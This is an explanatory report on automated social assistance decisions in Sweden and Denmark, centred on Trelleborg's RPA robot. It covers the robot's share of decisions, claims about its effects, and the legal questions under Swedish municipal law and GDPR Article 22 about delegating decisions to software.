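# Automated social assistance decisions in Sweden and Denmark, and what they teach about delegating judgment to AI

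## Social assistance in Sweden and Denmark, and why it calls for judgment

Social assistance (*ekonomiskt bistånd* in Swedish, *kontanthjælp* in Danish) is the means-tested cash benefit that municipalities in Sweden and Denmark pay as a last resort to people who cannot support themselves through wages, savings, unemployment insurance or sickness benefit. Traditionally, a municipal caseworker investigated and decided each application. Software now does part of that work. Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, has used it since 2017 to decide monthly applications, and since 2020–21 every Danish municipality has run its benefits through one shared system, *Kommunernes Ydelsessystem* (KY). Most of this software follows fixed rules that people wrote, so its suitability for the task depends largely on how far a decision about social assistance consists of applying rules.

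In Sweden about 142,000 households, or three per cent of the total, received social assistance at some point in 2025, according to *Statistics on Financial Assistance 2025* (2026) from Socialstyrelsen, the National Board of Health and Welfare. These households included nearly 247,000 people, 73,000 of them children, and the municipalities paid them SEK 11.2 billion. Nearly half of the adults needed assistance because they were unemployed, and the other common reasons were illness and social barriers. Single men without children made up the largest group of households, but single mothers were the most likely to receive assistance, at nearly eleven per cent. The support is meant to be temporary, but about 45 per cent of the households received it for ten months or more. Most recipients expect a new decision every month, so caseworkers see many of the same people repeatedly.

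### The parts of a Swedish decision

Under Sweden's Social Services Act (Svensk författningssamling, 2025), anyone who cannot meet their own needs or get them met in another way has a right to assistance. The assistance must secure "a reasonable standard of living" (*skälig levnadsnivå*). It consists of income support for regular expenses and money for other living costs, such as dental treatment. Income support accounted for 94 per cent of payments in 2024 (Socialstyrelsen, 2025).

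Income support starts from the national norm (*riksnorm*), a sum the government sets each year for food, clothes, leisure, hygiene, a telephone and similar items. For 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i socialtjänstförordningen (2025:468)* (2025) gives a single adult who lives alone 5,220 kronor a month, of which 3,940 is for personal costs and 1,280 for household costs. Income support also covers "reasonable costs" for housing, household electricity, travel to work, home insurance, and membership of a union and an unemployment fund. The Act names these items but gives no amounts, so municipalities set their own benchmarks. In Gothenburg, for instance, the city executive office proposed using the Social Insurance Agency's average and highest housing costs to guide how high a rent the city can approve in 2026 (Göteborgs Stad (2026)).

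People who can work must also be available to the labour market to have a right to income support, unless they have "acceptable reasons" not to be. Since 1 July 2026, people who have received support for at least three months in a row must take part in activities when they are not applying for jobs or studying, except for some groups, such as parents on leave with a child under one (Riksdagen's *Income support system to be reformed*).

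An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Anna lives alone and has had income support for eight months. She earns 4,000 kronor a month after tax from a few hours of cleaning. Her rent is 900 kronor above the municipality's benchmark. She did not apply for any jobs last month because she was looking after her sick mother. Her dentist has proposed treatment that would cost 2,500 kronor.

| Item | Kronor | How the caseworker settles it |
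|---|---|---|
| National norm, single adult | 5,220 | Arithmetic |
| Rent | 8,400 | Discretion: is it reasonable? |
| Electricity, insurance, unemployment fund | 700 | Mostly arithmetic, from the bills |
| Wages, with 25 per cent disregarded | −3,000 | Arithmetic |
| **Income support for the month** | **11,320** | |
| Availability for work | all or nothing | Discretion: was the reason acceptable? |
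| Dental treatment | 2,500 | Discretion: does a reasonable standard of living require it? |

The wage deduction is simple enough for a program to apply without help. After six months in a row on income support, the caseworker ignores a quarter of a person's earnings. The rent is harder to decide. If the caseworker allows only the benchmark amount, Anna gets 10,420 kronor, but she may have no cheaper flat to move to, or she may lose the cleaning job if she moves. She may get nothing if the caseworker does not accept her reason for not applying for any jobs. Income support, where the Act lists every item, accounts for 94 per cent of the money, which is a fair argument for automation. But that figure includes the rent, and it leaves out everyone whose application failed at the work test.

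The Act does not define "reasonable standard of living", and people disagree about whether the current amounts provide one. Sweden's city mission charities argue that the assistance has become harder to get and is no longer enough (Sveriges Stadsmissioner, 2025).

The arithmetic part will become more mechanical on 1 January 2027, when the norm starts to follow a formula in Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i socialtjänstförordningen (2025:468)* (2026). The government takes a reference value, multiplies it by the change in consumer prices (excluding housing) since June 2024, adds two per cent and rounds to the nearest ten kronor. For someone like Anna, the reference values are 4,269 and 694 kronor. If prices had risen by two per cent, her norm would be 4,440 + 720 = 5,160 kronor. The government set the actual figures on 12 November 2026 and announced them in Regeringskansliet's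 *Regeringen har fastställt riksnormen för 2027* (2026).

The same reform leaves less room for judgment, mostly by changing an adjective. Until the end of 2026, a municipality must go above the norm in an individual case if there are "special reasons" (*särskilda skäl*). Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i socialtjänstlagen (2025:400)* (2026), that remains the test for children and for school pupils under 21, but everyone else will need "exceptional reasons" (*synnerliga skäl*). The 2027 text also requires the municipality to refuse or reduce support for people who stay away from an assigned work placement without an acceptable reason, unless special reasons speak against it, whereas the 2025 text only allows the municipality to do so. Somebody still has to decide which reasons are special or exceptional. A program can check whether a caseworker has ticked the box, but the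 Act contains no test that the program could apply in the caseworker's place.

### Discretion

Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to judge what a particular case requires. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring of restrictions around it. Jönsson (2021), in *Handlingsutrymme i en professionell kontext*, applies this comparison to Swedish caseworkers. Some rules leave them almost no discretion. For example, they must ignore what children living at home earn from their own work, up to an annual ceiling. Another rule says that the municipality may give further assistance "if there are reasons for it", so a caseworker and an applicant can agree on every fact and still disagree about the outcome. Dworkin also used "discretion" for decisions that nobody else can reverse. Caseworkers have some of this power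 too, since no one can appeal against an approval.

Jönsson also argues that discretion is the activity of weighing reasons for one permitted option over another, because if it meant only picking one of the options the rules permit, a computer could do it and municipalities would not need trained social workers.

It is less clear how much of this weighing caseworkers do. Earlier studies reviewed in Jönsson's *Professionellt pappersgöra* (2023) found that whether an application is approved can depend on the municipality and the caseworker. Yet caseworkers often describe the field as rigid and law-bound, work that "anyone" could do, and a government inquiry in the 1970s proposed transferring some groups of recipients to the social insurance office. Jönsson's own interviews and analysis of decision texts suggest how both can be true. Caseworkers treat the law as a floor and the municipality's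 guidelines as a ceiling, and workplace habits settle much of what lies between. They sometimes contest one of these limits but often comply with all of them.

Staff are supposed to be able to go beyond the guidelines when someone's needs require it. Söderköpings kommun tells its staff to treat them as guidance rather than binding rules, because nobody can foresee every kind of need. The uneven outcomes are probably the best argument for automation, since two people in the same position ought to get the same answer. But a program produces uniform outcomes by applying the guideline every time, even to people it does not fit, and the duty to examine individual need exists for those people.

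### Danish cash assistance

Danish cash assistance relies more on fixed rates. A person qualifies after a change in circumstances, such as illness, unemployment or the end of a relationship, if they have no other way to meet their needs (Rudersdal Kommune's *Oversigt over sagsbehandlingstider i Jobcenteret* (2023)). Since 1 July 2025 there have been three basic rates, according to the national labour market agency, STAR (2024). The lowest was DKK 6,789 a month in 2025, according to Københavns Kommune. The reform also abolished the 225-hour rule, which cut the benefit of people who had not done 225 hours of ordinary work in the past year. Job centres made many of the judgments, assessing people's capacity for work and following up their job search, while benefit offices calculated and paid the benefit. Under the 225-hour rule, an exemption for limited work capacity had its own registration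 code, and STAR (2025) sent the notice of the code's removal to job centre managers and their staff. So a judgment about someone's health reached the benefit office as an entry in a register. This matters because KY has wrongly cut some recipients' payments. Since 1 February 2026 municipalities have been free to organise this work as they like, after what the employment ministry, Beskæftigelsesministeriet, calls the abolition of the job centre regime.

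### Who decides, and who can correct a decision

In Sweden, the legal power to decide belongs to the *socialnämnd*, the municipal committee of politicians responsible for social services. The committee delegates this power to caseworkers, who decide in its name, and since 2022 it has also been able to delegate it to an automated decision function. The committee can write guidelines, but it cannot take away what the Act guarantees.

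An applicant who is refused assistance can appeal to an administrative court. The court reads the written reasons for the refusal and can replace the committee's decision with its own. It cannot go looking for mistakes, so it never sees errors that applicants do not notice or lack the energy to fight.

Danish appeals go to *Ankestyrelsen*, a national appeals board that is an administrative authority, not a court. It rules on the substance of individual claims and publishes guiding rulings for later cases. Ankestyrelsen (2020) collected some of these for a meeting on how municipalities deduct income and reclaim benefit. In one older case, listed by Københavns Kommune, a woman moved house in mid-May 2004, and the board held that the municipality where she lived on payment day owed her that month's benefit. Like the Swedish courts, the board depends on someone to bring an appeal. An applicant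 can still take its ruling to the ordinary courts.

Each country also has a parliamentary ombudsman, whom parliament elects to investigate authorities. Sweden's JO, which consists of four ombudsmen independent of one another, has supervised municipalities since 1957, according to its *Året i korthet*. The ombudsmen act on complaints or on their own initiative and choose what to examine. They can criticise an authority and ask parliament or the government to change a law. Neither they nor the Danish *Folketingets Ombudsmand* can overturn a decision or order a payment. Complaints to JO rose by about 3,700 in 2025, or 32 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 15,000. JO fully investigated about 500 cases, taking 306 days on average. Investigations this slow may be good enough for exposing a fault that affects everyone in a system, but they are little use to a person who cannot pay this month's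 rent.

Sweden's constitution gives anyone the right to read the documents that a public authority holds, unless a secrecy rule covers them. The authority must answer a request promptly.

### Automated decisions, decision support and drift

In an automated decision, a machine decides without any official taking an active part in the individual case. With decision support, software gathers facts and calculates or proposes an outcome, and an official formally decides. This distinction is clear in principle, but in practice a caseworker may approve every proposal after a few seconds. The caseworker's signature is then little evidence of whether the caseworker or the software made the judgment.

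Swedish municipalities have mostly used robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to do what a clerk does on screen. *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* (Arnelid, 2021), a field study at the national association of municipalities, describes a robot that logs in, ticks boxes, copies data between systems, calculates and then proposes approval or refusal. According to Arnelid, municipal law at the time allowed the robot only to propose decisions. Researchers disagree about whether RPA counts as a narrow form of AI. Those who think it doesn't point out that it cannot learn or draw conclusions, and that a human must handle any exception the programmers did not foresee.

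A learned model, by contrast, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by people. Large language models are the best-known example. When an RPA robot makes a mistake, someone can in principle find and read the faulty rule, but a learned model may contain no such rule. Either kind of software can make automated decisions or serve as decision support.

Drift occurs when a system, or the practice around it, gradually departs from what the law or its purpose requires without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a municipality programs its software to flag rents above a benchmark so that caseworkers look at them more closely. Caseworkers short of time begin to refuse whatever is flagged, and after a few years the benchmark has become a limit that no politician voted for. Drift can also occur when the law changes but the software doesn't. Swedish rules changed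 in July 2025 and July 2026 and will change again in January 2027, and a program that nobody updates departs a little further from the law each time.

### Timeline

- **2017:** Trelleborg begins to decide monthly applications with software.
- **2018:** Sweden's new Administrative Procedure Act opens the way for automated decisions, but the Local Government Act does not follow.
- **End of 2019:** Seventeen Swedish municipalities have automated the handling of social assistance, and over a hundred plan to.
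- **2020:** The Swedish government appoints a committee to work out how municipalities could make automated decisions.
- **2020–21:** All Danish municipalities move to KY.
- **2022:** Swedish municipal committees gain the power to delegate decisions to an automated function.
- **1 July 2025:** Sweden's new Social Services Act and Denmark's cash assistance reform both take effect.
- **1 February 2026:** Denmark abolishes the job centre regime.
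- **1 July 2026:** Sweden's activity requirement for people on income support begins.

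## How Trelleborg's software handles an application

Trelleborg, a town of about 40,000 people, began using an RPA robot named Ernst for social assistance in spring 2017. The closest description of its work is *Robot takeover* (2019), in which the information systems researchers Ranerup and Henriksen followed an application from the online form to the final message, using interviews, municipal documents and their own walk-through of the form. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, adds some details in its 2020 article *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*. Trelleborg may have changed the system since then.

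### First applications

People handle first applications. The applicant gives more information than a renewal requires, such as whether they have a tenancy contract and how many people live in the home. They then book a meeting, usually for the next day, with a caseworker from the municipality's labour market department, which took over social assistance from social services.

The caseworker checks whether the applicant has registered with the employment service, applied for jobs and written a CV. Staff try to keep this check short and spend the rest of the meeting on how the person could find work. The meeting ends with a written activity plan, which the caseworker also enters in the online platform with follow-up dates. Other caseworkers deal with the money and are in contact with applicants only by mail or phone.

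This meeting is where an official judges whether someone is available for work. The robot only uses the result.

### A monthly renewal, step by step

After the first application, the person reapplies every month. They log in with an electronic ID and enter details of their household, income and expenses, such as rent, broadband, medicine, childcare and home insurance. The instructions are in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants have to write in Swedish. Those who can't manage the form can get help at a desk in the town hall or apply on paper. The robot can only start from an online form, and in 2016 about a quarter of applications were not made online.

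Applicants do not have to attach receipts or bank statements, which a local politician described as trusting people to do their best. Staff check every tenth application against documents. One February they checked all of them, which slowed decisions. If staff choose applications at random, a person who applies twelve months in a row has a 28 per cent chance of never being checked.

The robot logs in to the case management system as a caseworker would, copies the form into it and moves the figures to an Excel sheet. It then looks up the applicant's other income, such as pensions, student aid and unemployment benefit, through a national service that draws on seven agencies. The robot also compares the form with last month's. If the person's situation has changed significantly, it stops and passes the application to a caseworker. AlgorithmWatch gives no threshold for "significantly", so it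 is hard to tell whether a rent rise of 150 kronor would be enough.

Next the robot checks the activity plan. If there is no active plan, or the plan has no follow-up dates, the outcome is a refusal. On this description, a missing date has the same effect whether the applicant skipped a meeting or the caseworker forgot to enter the next one. People who are unable to work need a certificate instead, and one caseworker is assigned to help them with the forms.

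The calculation is the norm plus accepted expenses minus income. To program it, Trelleborg filmed a caseworker at work and had the robot repeat the steps. This is a quick way to build a robot, but it preserves the caseworker's habits. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, speaking about municipalities in general, told AlgorithmWatch that they expect a robot to be impartial but model it on the way their staff already work.

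The decision can be an approval, a partial approval or a refusal. Approvals were automated first because they need almost no explanation. In 2017 the robot could not handle an application that failed on two or three items, and caseworkers made all the refusals. By July 2018 staff had written template texts for refusals and rules for choosing between them, and the robot began to issue some refusals itself, for instance when the activity plan was missing. Its legal authority to decide anything was in dispute at the time. A mistaken refusal does the most harm, because it may leave the applicant with no money for rent.

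If the robot approves the application, it also makes the payment. The applicant gets a text message and an email, then logs in to read the decision and the instructions for appealing. Caseworkers handle the appeals.

Staff were vague with applicants about the robot's role. In *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, Ranerup and Henriksen quote a caseworker who avoids telling people that a robot manages their application: "We say that it is read automatically." A manager did not know how many applicants were aware that robots made decisions.

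### How many applications the robot decides

Trelleborg's robot finishes only about a third of applications, despite the municipality's reputation for full automation. By August 2017 it handled roughly 70 per cent of applications with help from caseworkers, and it made the decision in 41 per cent of those, or 29 per cent of the total. *Handling welfare support with RPA*, a set of slides from Trelleborg's Department of Labour dated October 2018, shows that in the months from January to August the robot did the calculation in 63 to 79 per cent of cases, and the decision and payment in 26 to 37 per cent. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch put the robot's share at around one in three renewals.

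The share barely moved in three years, although managers had expected it to grow. The gap between the two sets of figures represents the roughly four in ten cases where the robot could do the calculations but a person still had to decide.

### Costs above the norm

The department's slides list "other expenses above norm" as a separate, apparently manual step after payment. These are costs that the national norm and the ordinary items of income support do not cover. Östhammar municipality, for example, also adds childcare routinely but assesses any other expense individually.

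Some of these assessments are about very small sums. Trelleborgs kommun (2025) asked the government to make sure that its proposed new norm covered self-care, because otherwise staff would have to examine every purchase of plasters and painkillers. This is difficult partly because the official norm has consisted only of totals since 2012, according to Socialstyrelsen's *Riksnormen för ekonomiskt bistånd 2006–2026*, so caseworkers can't look up how much of it is for medicine. In Göteborgs Stad's own breakdown, 386 kronor of a single adult's 2026 norm is for hygiene, but households can spend the money as they like. From 2027 the National Board of Health and Welfare has to publish an official breakdown that includes health and hygiene.

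Local guidelines turn other assessments into something closer to rules. Trelleborg's labour market committee also reports on social assistance in the neighbouring municipality of Svedala, whose committee revised its guidelines in February 2025. According to Svedala kommun's *Socialnämnden protokoll* (2025), people there can now get up to 4,000 kronor for a computer once every 36 months, instead of every 24. They can get help with storing their belongings for three months, down from six, and can no longer get help with the cost of a gym card. A program could easily check when someone last got a computer. Storage decisions would be harder to automate, because the explanation given for the limit allows a longer period when there is a particular reason.

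### An ordinary month and an unusual one

Maria, an invented applicant, lives with her eight-year-old daughter and has an active plan with follow-up dates. Her October application is the same as September's. Her November application adds a 3,000 kronor transfer from her sister and a request for 1,600 kronor to replace her daughter's broken bed. The norm amounts are those for 2026 in Svensk författningssamling.

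| Item | October, kronor | November, kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, single adult | 3,940 | 3,940 |
| Norm, child aged 7–10 | 3,820 | 3,820 |
| Norm, household of two | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| Rent | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| Electricity, insurance, unemployment fund | 750 | 750 |
| Benefits from the Social Insurance Agency | −6,100 | −6,100 |
| Money from her sister | 0 | −3,000 or 0 |
| Bed | 0 | 0 or 1,600 |
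| **Assistance for the month** | **12,120** | **9,120 to 13,720** |

The rules are enough to decide the October application. The benefits match the registers, the rent is unchanged and the plan is in order, so the robot approves the application and pays 12,120 kronor.

In November the software should stop, because Maria has declared a new income. A caseworker has to find out what the money was for. If it was a gift towards living costs, it probably reduces the support. But her sister may have sent it for the bed. In that case, counting it as income and also refusing the bed would leave Maria worse off than if she had never asked for help. The caseworker also has to decide whether a reasonable standard of living requires a new bed this month. Depending on the answers, Maria gets 9,120, 10,720, 12,120 or 13,720 kronor. A program can calculate all four amounts, but it has no rule for choosing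 between them.

If Maria had asked only for the bed, the robot might have paid the ordinary support and left the decision about the bed to a caseworker. It would probably have paid the full 12,120 kronor if she had not mentioned the transfer, because the registers do not cover gifts between sisters.

Eleonore Schlyter, the manager responsible, told AlgorithmWatch that everyone still gets an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets each person at the first application and a human checks any new circumstances. This argument is reasonable as long as new circumstances change something on the form, as Maria's transfer does. But if her daughter started refusing to go to school and Maria stayed at home with her, the rent, the benefits and the plan would all look the same as last month, so the robot would process the application without a human check. A caseworker would find out only at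 the next follow-up meeting, or if Maria got in touch.

The amounts will change in January 2027 even if Maria's circumstances stay the same. Under the new formula, with the same two per cent price rise as in Anna's example, the norm for Maria's household would fall by 750 kronor to 8,420. Johansson (2026) reported in *Försörjningsstödet sänks för flera grupper nästa år* that the actual amounts will leave most groups with less, and that large families will lose the most.

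Families with more than three children at home face a new deduction for each child after the third. Under the formula in Svensk författningssamling, the deduction is the average personal cost of a child across ages 0 to 20, multiplied by 0.375 for couples and by 0.2 for other households. Before any price adjustment, the reference values give an average of 3,283 kronor, so the deduction is 1,230 kronor per child for a couple and 650 for a single parent. A child who lives alternately with each parent counts as half. The rule is well suited to software, provided that someone programs it correctly and on time. The old rules still apply only to applications that arrived before 1 January and concern the time before that date, so the program has to check both when an application arrived and what period it covers.

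### Did the robot cut waiting times?

According to OECD OPSI's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, an entry in the OECD's collection of public sector innovations, Trelleborg cut the handling time from ten days to one. The original time is uncertain, because Ranerup and Henriksen put it at about eight days, as does a Trelleborg manager in a customer story from UiPath, which sells the robot software.

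The timing is a bigger problem for the claim. Decisions already took one day in December 2014, nine months before Trelleborg introduced the online form and more than two years before it began using the robot for social assistance. In 2015, 97 per cent of applicants got their decision within a day. The municipality had simplified the process, opened the help desk and begun to see applicants almost immediately. By Trelleborg's own account, the robot cut decisions that could have taken two days to less than a minute. That matters to someone waiting for rent money, but it is a much smaller gain than nine days.

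### Did it replace eight caseworkers?

Eticas Foundation's *Trelleborg automated social benefits management* reports that the number of caseworkers fell from eleven to three because the system issues decisions automatically. The robot's share of the work seems too small to explain this drop. If every application took the same time and the robot handled a third of them completely, Trelleborg would still need about seven of the eleven caseworkers. Automatic calculation in many of the other cases would save more time, and so would no longer reading everyone's bank statements, a policy change that needed no robot.

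The number of caseworkers also depends on who is counted. Trelleborg said that it used the robot mainly to move staff from paperwork to meetings, and a manager told Ranerup and Henriksen that clients could now see a labour market secretary several times a week, where they used to see a social worker once a month. Those secretaries also cost money, so the fall from eleven to three people processing applications may well be accurate, but it does not measure how many staff the municipality saved.

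### Did it get people off assistance?

Trelleborg reports that about 450 people left assistance for work or studies in 2017, up from about 168 five years earlier. The department's slides show that the figure had already reached 369 in 2016. So 71 per cent of the increase, or 201 of 282 exits, came before the robot made its first decision.

Over the same years, Trelleborg changed nearly everything else about social assistance. Trelleborg's Department of Labour contrasts a "social perspective", which it associates with the right to support, with its own "labour market perspective", which puts the workplace first. Applicants had to follow an activity plan, and staff ran regular open houses where people got help with job applications and met employers who were recruiting. One politician admitted that perhaps not everyone wanted the plan, "but they get it anyway". In *Trelleborgsmodellen*, a master's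 thesis on the model's history, Höglund Rydén (2019) concluded that the model was much more than new technology and owed a lot to cooperation and trust between local politicians and officials.

The strongest evidence for the robot comes from 2016 to 2017, when exits rose by 81 and payments fell by 11 per cent, from 39.2 to 34.9 million kronor. The robot might have contributed to both if it gave staff more time to help people into work. But the work programme was running at the same time, and Trelleborg's figures include no comparison with similar towns that had only the robot or only the programme. They also don't show how many of the 450 later returned to assistance. When Trelleborg's managers talked about employment, they mostly credited the method.

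### How the people who ran it saw it

Ranerup and Henriksen studied which values people appealed to when they talked about the system. They interviewed two politicians, four managers and two caseworkers, read fourteen documents and sorted what they found under four headings. In the interviews, professionalism, which includes legality and accountability, came up 69 times, efficiency 57, service 41 and engagement with society 17. Efficiency's second place is a little surprising, since the project is known for its speed.

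They also found conflicting values. The municipality trusted applicants to report their own finances but was not fully open with them about the robot. It advertised lower costs while looking for other municipalities to share the cost of development, and it planned to spend another 600,000 kronor on the robot in 2018. Caseworkers said they had kept their discretion and now used it where it was needed, on appeals, expert opinions and rent debts. One insisted that a caseworker always stands behind a decision, which does not fit well with the municipality's figures on how many decisions the robot made.

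Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed only people who worked for the municipality or helped govern it, and they acknowledge that such people may be inclined to see the system favourably. They did not interview any applicants. The study is good evidence of how the process worked and what its managers wanted from it, but it can't establish whether the decisions were right.

### How the model spread

Trelleborg promoted its model through a newsletter with 550 subscribers and by entering innovation competitions. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, supported a programme in which 14 other municipalities were to find their own version of the model by March 2018.

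The national association of municipalities and regions, SKR, then took up automation on a larger scale. Arnelid spent three months at its offices and sat in on a project for municipalities that were about to automate social assistance. Each round had twelve municipalities and four meetings, and PwC consultants led the day that Arnelid describes. The official aim was for participants to take "the decisive step" and automate. SKR had also helped develop the national register service that the robots rely on, and in 2019 it asked the government to change the law so that municipalities could automate decisions. Arnelid calls the outlook behind this work a "utopia of automation", in which software is the key to well-functioning social services. SKR was so committed to automation that it was not well placed to ask whether Trelleborg's results came from the robot.

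The model met opposition in Kungsbacka, where 12 of the 16 social workers resigned when it was introduced in 2018. Most never came back. A union representative told AlgorithmWatch that the automated part might be illegal. Staff also feared that a department focused on work would miss social problems, such as children who were not doing well. By early 2020 Kungsbacka still had not fully automated its decisions.

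In other municipalities, online applications spread faster than automation. The share of municipalities with an online application rose from 9 per cent in 2017 to 36 per cent in SKR's survey of November 2019. In the same survey, 8 per cent used some form of automation, which roughly fits the count of 17 municipalities that had automated social assistance by the end of that year. Only Trelleborg let the software decide. Another finding of the survey was that 40 per cent planned to automate administrative work, but it is unclear how many did.

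The municipalities that automated generally chose decision support, according to Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*. In *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, Svensson (2023) studied five municipalities that used robots and doubted that the robots had made them more efficient, because the technology took up so many resources.

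No public record seems to show which software Trelleborg was running in 2025 or 2026. In its June 2025 consultation reply, Trelleborg welcomed a norm that would require fewer individual assessments and less time per application, but it did not mention the robot. The Svedala minutes from earlier that year do not mention it either.

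## Whether the law lets software decide

Trelleborg's robot began deciding applications in 2017, five years before Swedish law let municipal committees delegate decisions to software. Committees have had that power since July 2022, but neither the government nor parliament has told them whether they may use it for social assistance. Each municipality has to work that out for itself, and the answer differs for different parts of a decision.

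### The law before 2022

A committee can delegate its power to decide a single case or a whole group of cases. Until July 2022, the Local Government Act allowed it to delegate only to its chair or vice-chairs, a subcommittee, a member or substitute, or an employee, so it could not delegate decisions to software.

State agencies had more freedom than municipalities. The Administrative Procedure Act has allowed automated decisions since 1 July 2018. That Act also covers municipalities, so a municipality could argue that it needed no other permission. The municipalities' association, SKR (then called SKL), disagreed. Its reply to a government consultation, *Juridik som stöd för förvaltningens digitalisering* (2018), noted that the Administrative Procedure Act gives way to other laws and that the new Local Government Act had no rules on automated decisions. It concluded that a committee could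 not delegate its power to a fully automated procedure.

The gap looks like an accident. Lawmakers added the sentence about automated decisions late, so the bodies that had commented on the original proposal had no reason to ask what it meant for municipalities. SKL asked for a change in the law and said that municipalities already handled some cases wholly or partly by machine, such as renewals of social assistance.

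### Trelleborg's defence

Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union for social workers and other professionals, thought Trelleborg was breaking the law. In a January 2020 newspaper article, its chief economist, Simon Vinge, and its chair, Heike Erkers, argued that the robot's decisions were illegal because the municipality's delegation rules did not cover them. This objection would apply even if every payment were correct, because a decision has to be made by someone with the authority to make it. Trelleborg could not have solved the problem by adding the robot to its delegation rules, because the Act did not allow that.

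Trelleborg said it made no fully automated decisions. The project's manager gave two reasons in 2018. Every case had an assigned official who was formally accountable for it, and an official in the labour market department had already judged the main question in social assistance, which was whether the applicant was available for work. On this view, the robot was decision support even when it calculated the amount, approved the application and sent the money.

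This defence does not fit the legal definition well, because a decision is automated unless an official takes an active part in that individual decision. The definition comes from the preparation of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Regeringen's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), the government bill that later changed the law, repeats it. An official who never opens the application takes no active part in deciding it, even if their name is on the file. A named official is still useful, because the applicant needs someone to contact and the municipality needs someone to correct mistakes.

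The argument about availability is better, because an official did judge something. But each renewal is a new application that leads to a new decision. If Maria, the applicant in the earlier example, agreed her activity plan with a caseworker in August, that caseworker took part in August's assessment. In October the robot only checks that the plan is still there and adds up the figures. In 2018 the robot began to issue refusals when a plan was missing. The argument is weaker still for these refusals, because a missing plan does not show that any official has judged anything.

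The government also wrote in the bill that municipal law already let municipalities automate every step except the decision itself, which counts against Trelleborg. If an assigned official and an earlier assessment had been enough to make a robot's decision an official's, any municipality could have used Trelleborg's method, and a new law would have been much less necessary. This suggests the union was probably right about the law before 2022.

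### SCHUFA and Article 22

Municipalities also have to follow Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows them and provides suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities have given the refusal of a statutory benefit, such as housing benefit, as an example of a legal effect, and a refusal of social assistance is hard to distinguish from that.

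In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a defence much like Trelleborg's, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts, and lenders use them. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not explain the score because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

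This matters most to the municipalities that chose decision support. If a caseworker signs nearly everything the robot proposes, the proposal itself may count as the decision under the GDPR. That depends on how much officials actually review, not on whether the municipality calls its software decision support.

The ruling may not fully apply to social assistance. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a municipality both runs the robot and answers to the applicant, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. The score was also profiling, which means automated analysis or prediction of things like a person's finances, health or reliability, whereas a robot that subtracts wages from the norm predicts nothing. In the 2022 bill, the government repeated its earlier view that some circumstances suggest Article 22 covers only decisions that involve profiling, but that nobody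 could be certain without case law. SCHUFA did not settle this question. The article's wording suggests that it covers other decisions too, because "including profiling" would be a strange phrase if it covered only profiling.

The ruling also does not change Swedish municipal law, so a municipality has to comply with both that law and the GDPR. A proposal could be an automated decision under the GDPR even if the caseworker who signs it has all the authority that the Local Government Act requires.

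### What committees may now delegate

The government built the reform on an inquiry by Marianne Eliason, a former judge of one of Sweden's supreme courts. *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner* (SOU, 2021), her report, proposed letting committees delegate decisions to an "automated decision function". Delegation is normally to a person, so Eliason described the software as a kind of "digital subject". Parliament adopted the change, and since 1 July 2022 chapter 6, section 37 of the Act has let a committee delegate a single case or a group of cases to software.

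Section 38 sets the limits. Its present wording, from Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), contains two lists. A committee cannot delegate the following to anyone:

- the goals, direction, scope or quality of its work
- its proposals and statements to the municipal council, and its statements on appeals against decisions by the full committee or council
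- the exercise of public authority over individuals in cases that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of major importance
- citizens' proposals that the council has passed to it
- anything that another law says it cannot delegate

It also cannot delegate these to software, although an employee may be able to decide them:

- decisions that people challenge through legality review, a limited form of appeal
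- decisions that nobody can appeal
- public procurement
- authorisation and choice systems, in which people choose among approved providers

The second list comes from Article 22, which requires national law to provide suitable safeguards where the article applies. The government thought the Administrative Procedure Act already does this, because it lets people see their file, respond to new information, have mistakes corrected, and appeal. Where people lack some of these rights, the government did not want software to decide.

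The law was unclear on decisions that carry no right of appeal. The preamble to the GDPR mentions a right to challenge an automated decision, but it may mean only that a human must look at the case again. With no ruling from the EU court, the government chose the cautious reading. It added that an appeal lets a court examine the decision and send the case back if the committee's investigation was inadequate. Legality review offers much less, since the SOU inquiry pointed out that only members of the municipality can use it, so the person a decision concerns may have no standing. In a legality review, a court can strike down an unlawful decision but can't replace it with the right one.

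Oddly, this excludes some simple decisions. *Automatiserad ärendehantering* (Annergard and Mårtensson 2018), a guide for municipal leaders published by the municipalities' association, uses residents' parking as its example of a simple process. A person who is registered at a certain address and owns a car has a right to a permit, and two registers show whether they qualify. But nobody can appeal a decision about residents' parking, so a committee cannot delegate it to software. Social assistance involves far more judgment, but applicants have a full right of appeal, so it is not on the list of excluded decisions.

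The same thing happens with school transport, within a single section of the Education Act. When a pupil has a right to transport because of the distance to school, the family can make an ordinary appeal and the committee can delegate the decision to software. When the family has chosen another school, the pupil gets transport only if the municipality can arrange it without organisational or financial difficulty. The family can then use only legality review, so software may not decide. The result is sensible in this case, since distance is easier to program than organisational difficulty. But section 38 sorts decisions by how people can contest them, and a decision that is open to ordinary appeal can still be very hard to automate.

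### Why the committee stays responsible

A committee is responsible for the decisions its employees make in its name, and the reform makes it responsible for the software's decisions too. Before delegating decisions to software, the committee must make sure that the law permits automation in that type of case. It must also assess the risks, consider whether some people need extra support, and plan how to monitor the system. Afterwards, it must have staff who can correct the software's mistakes and take over cases it can't process. The committee can take back a case before the software has decided it, or withdraw the delegation altogether.

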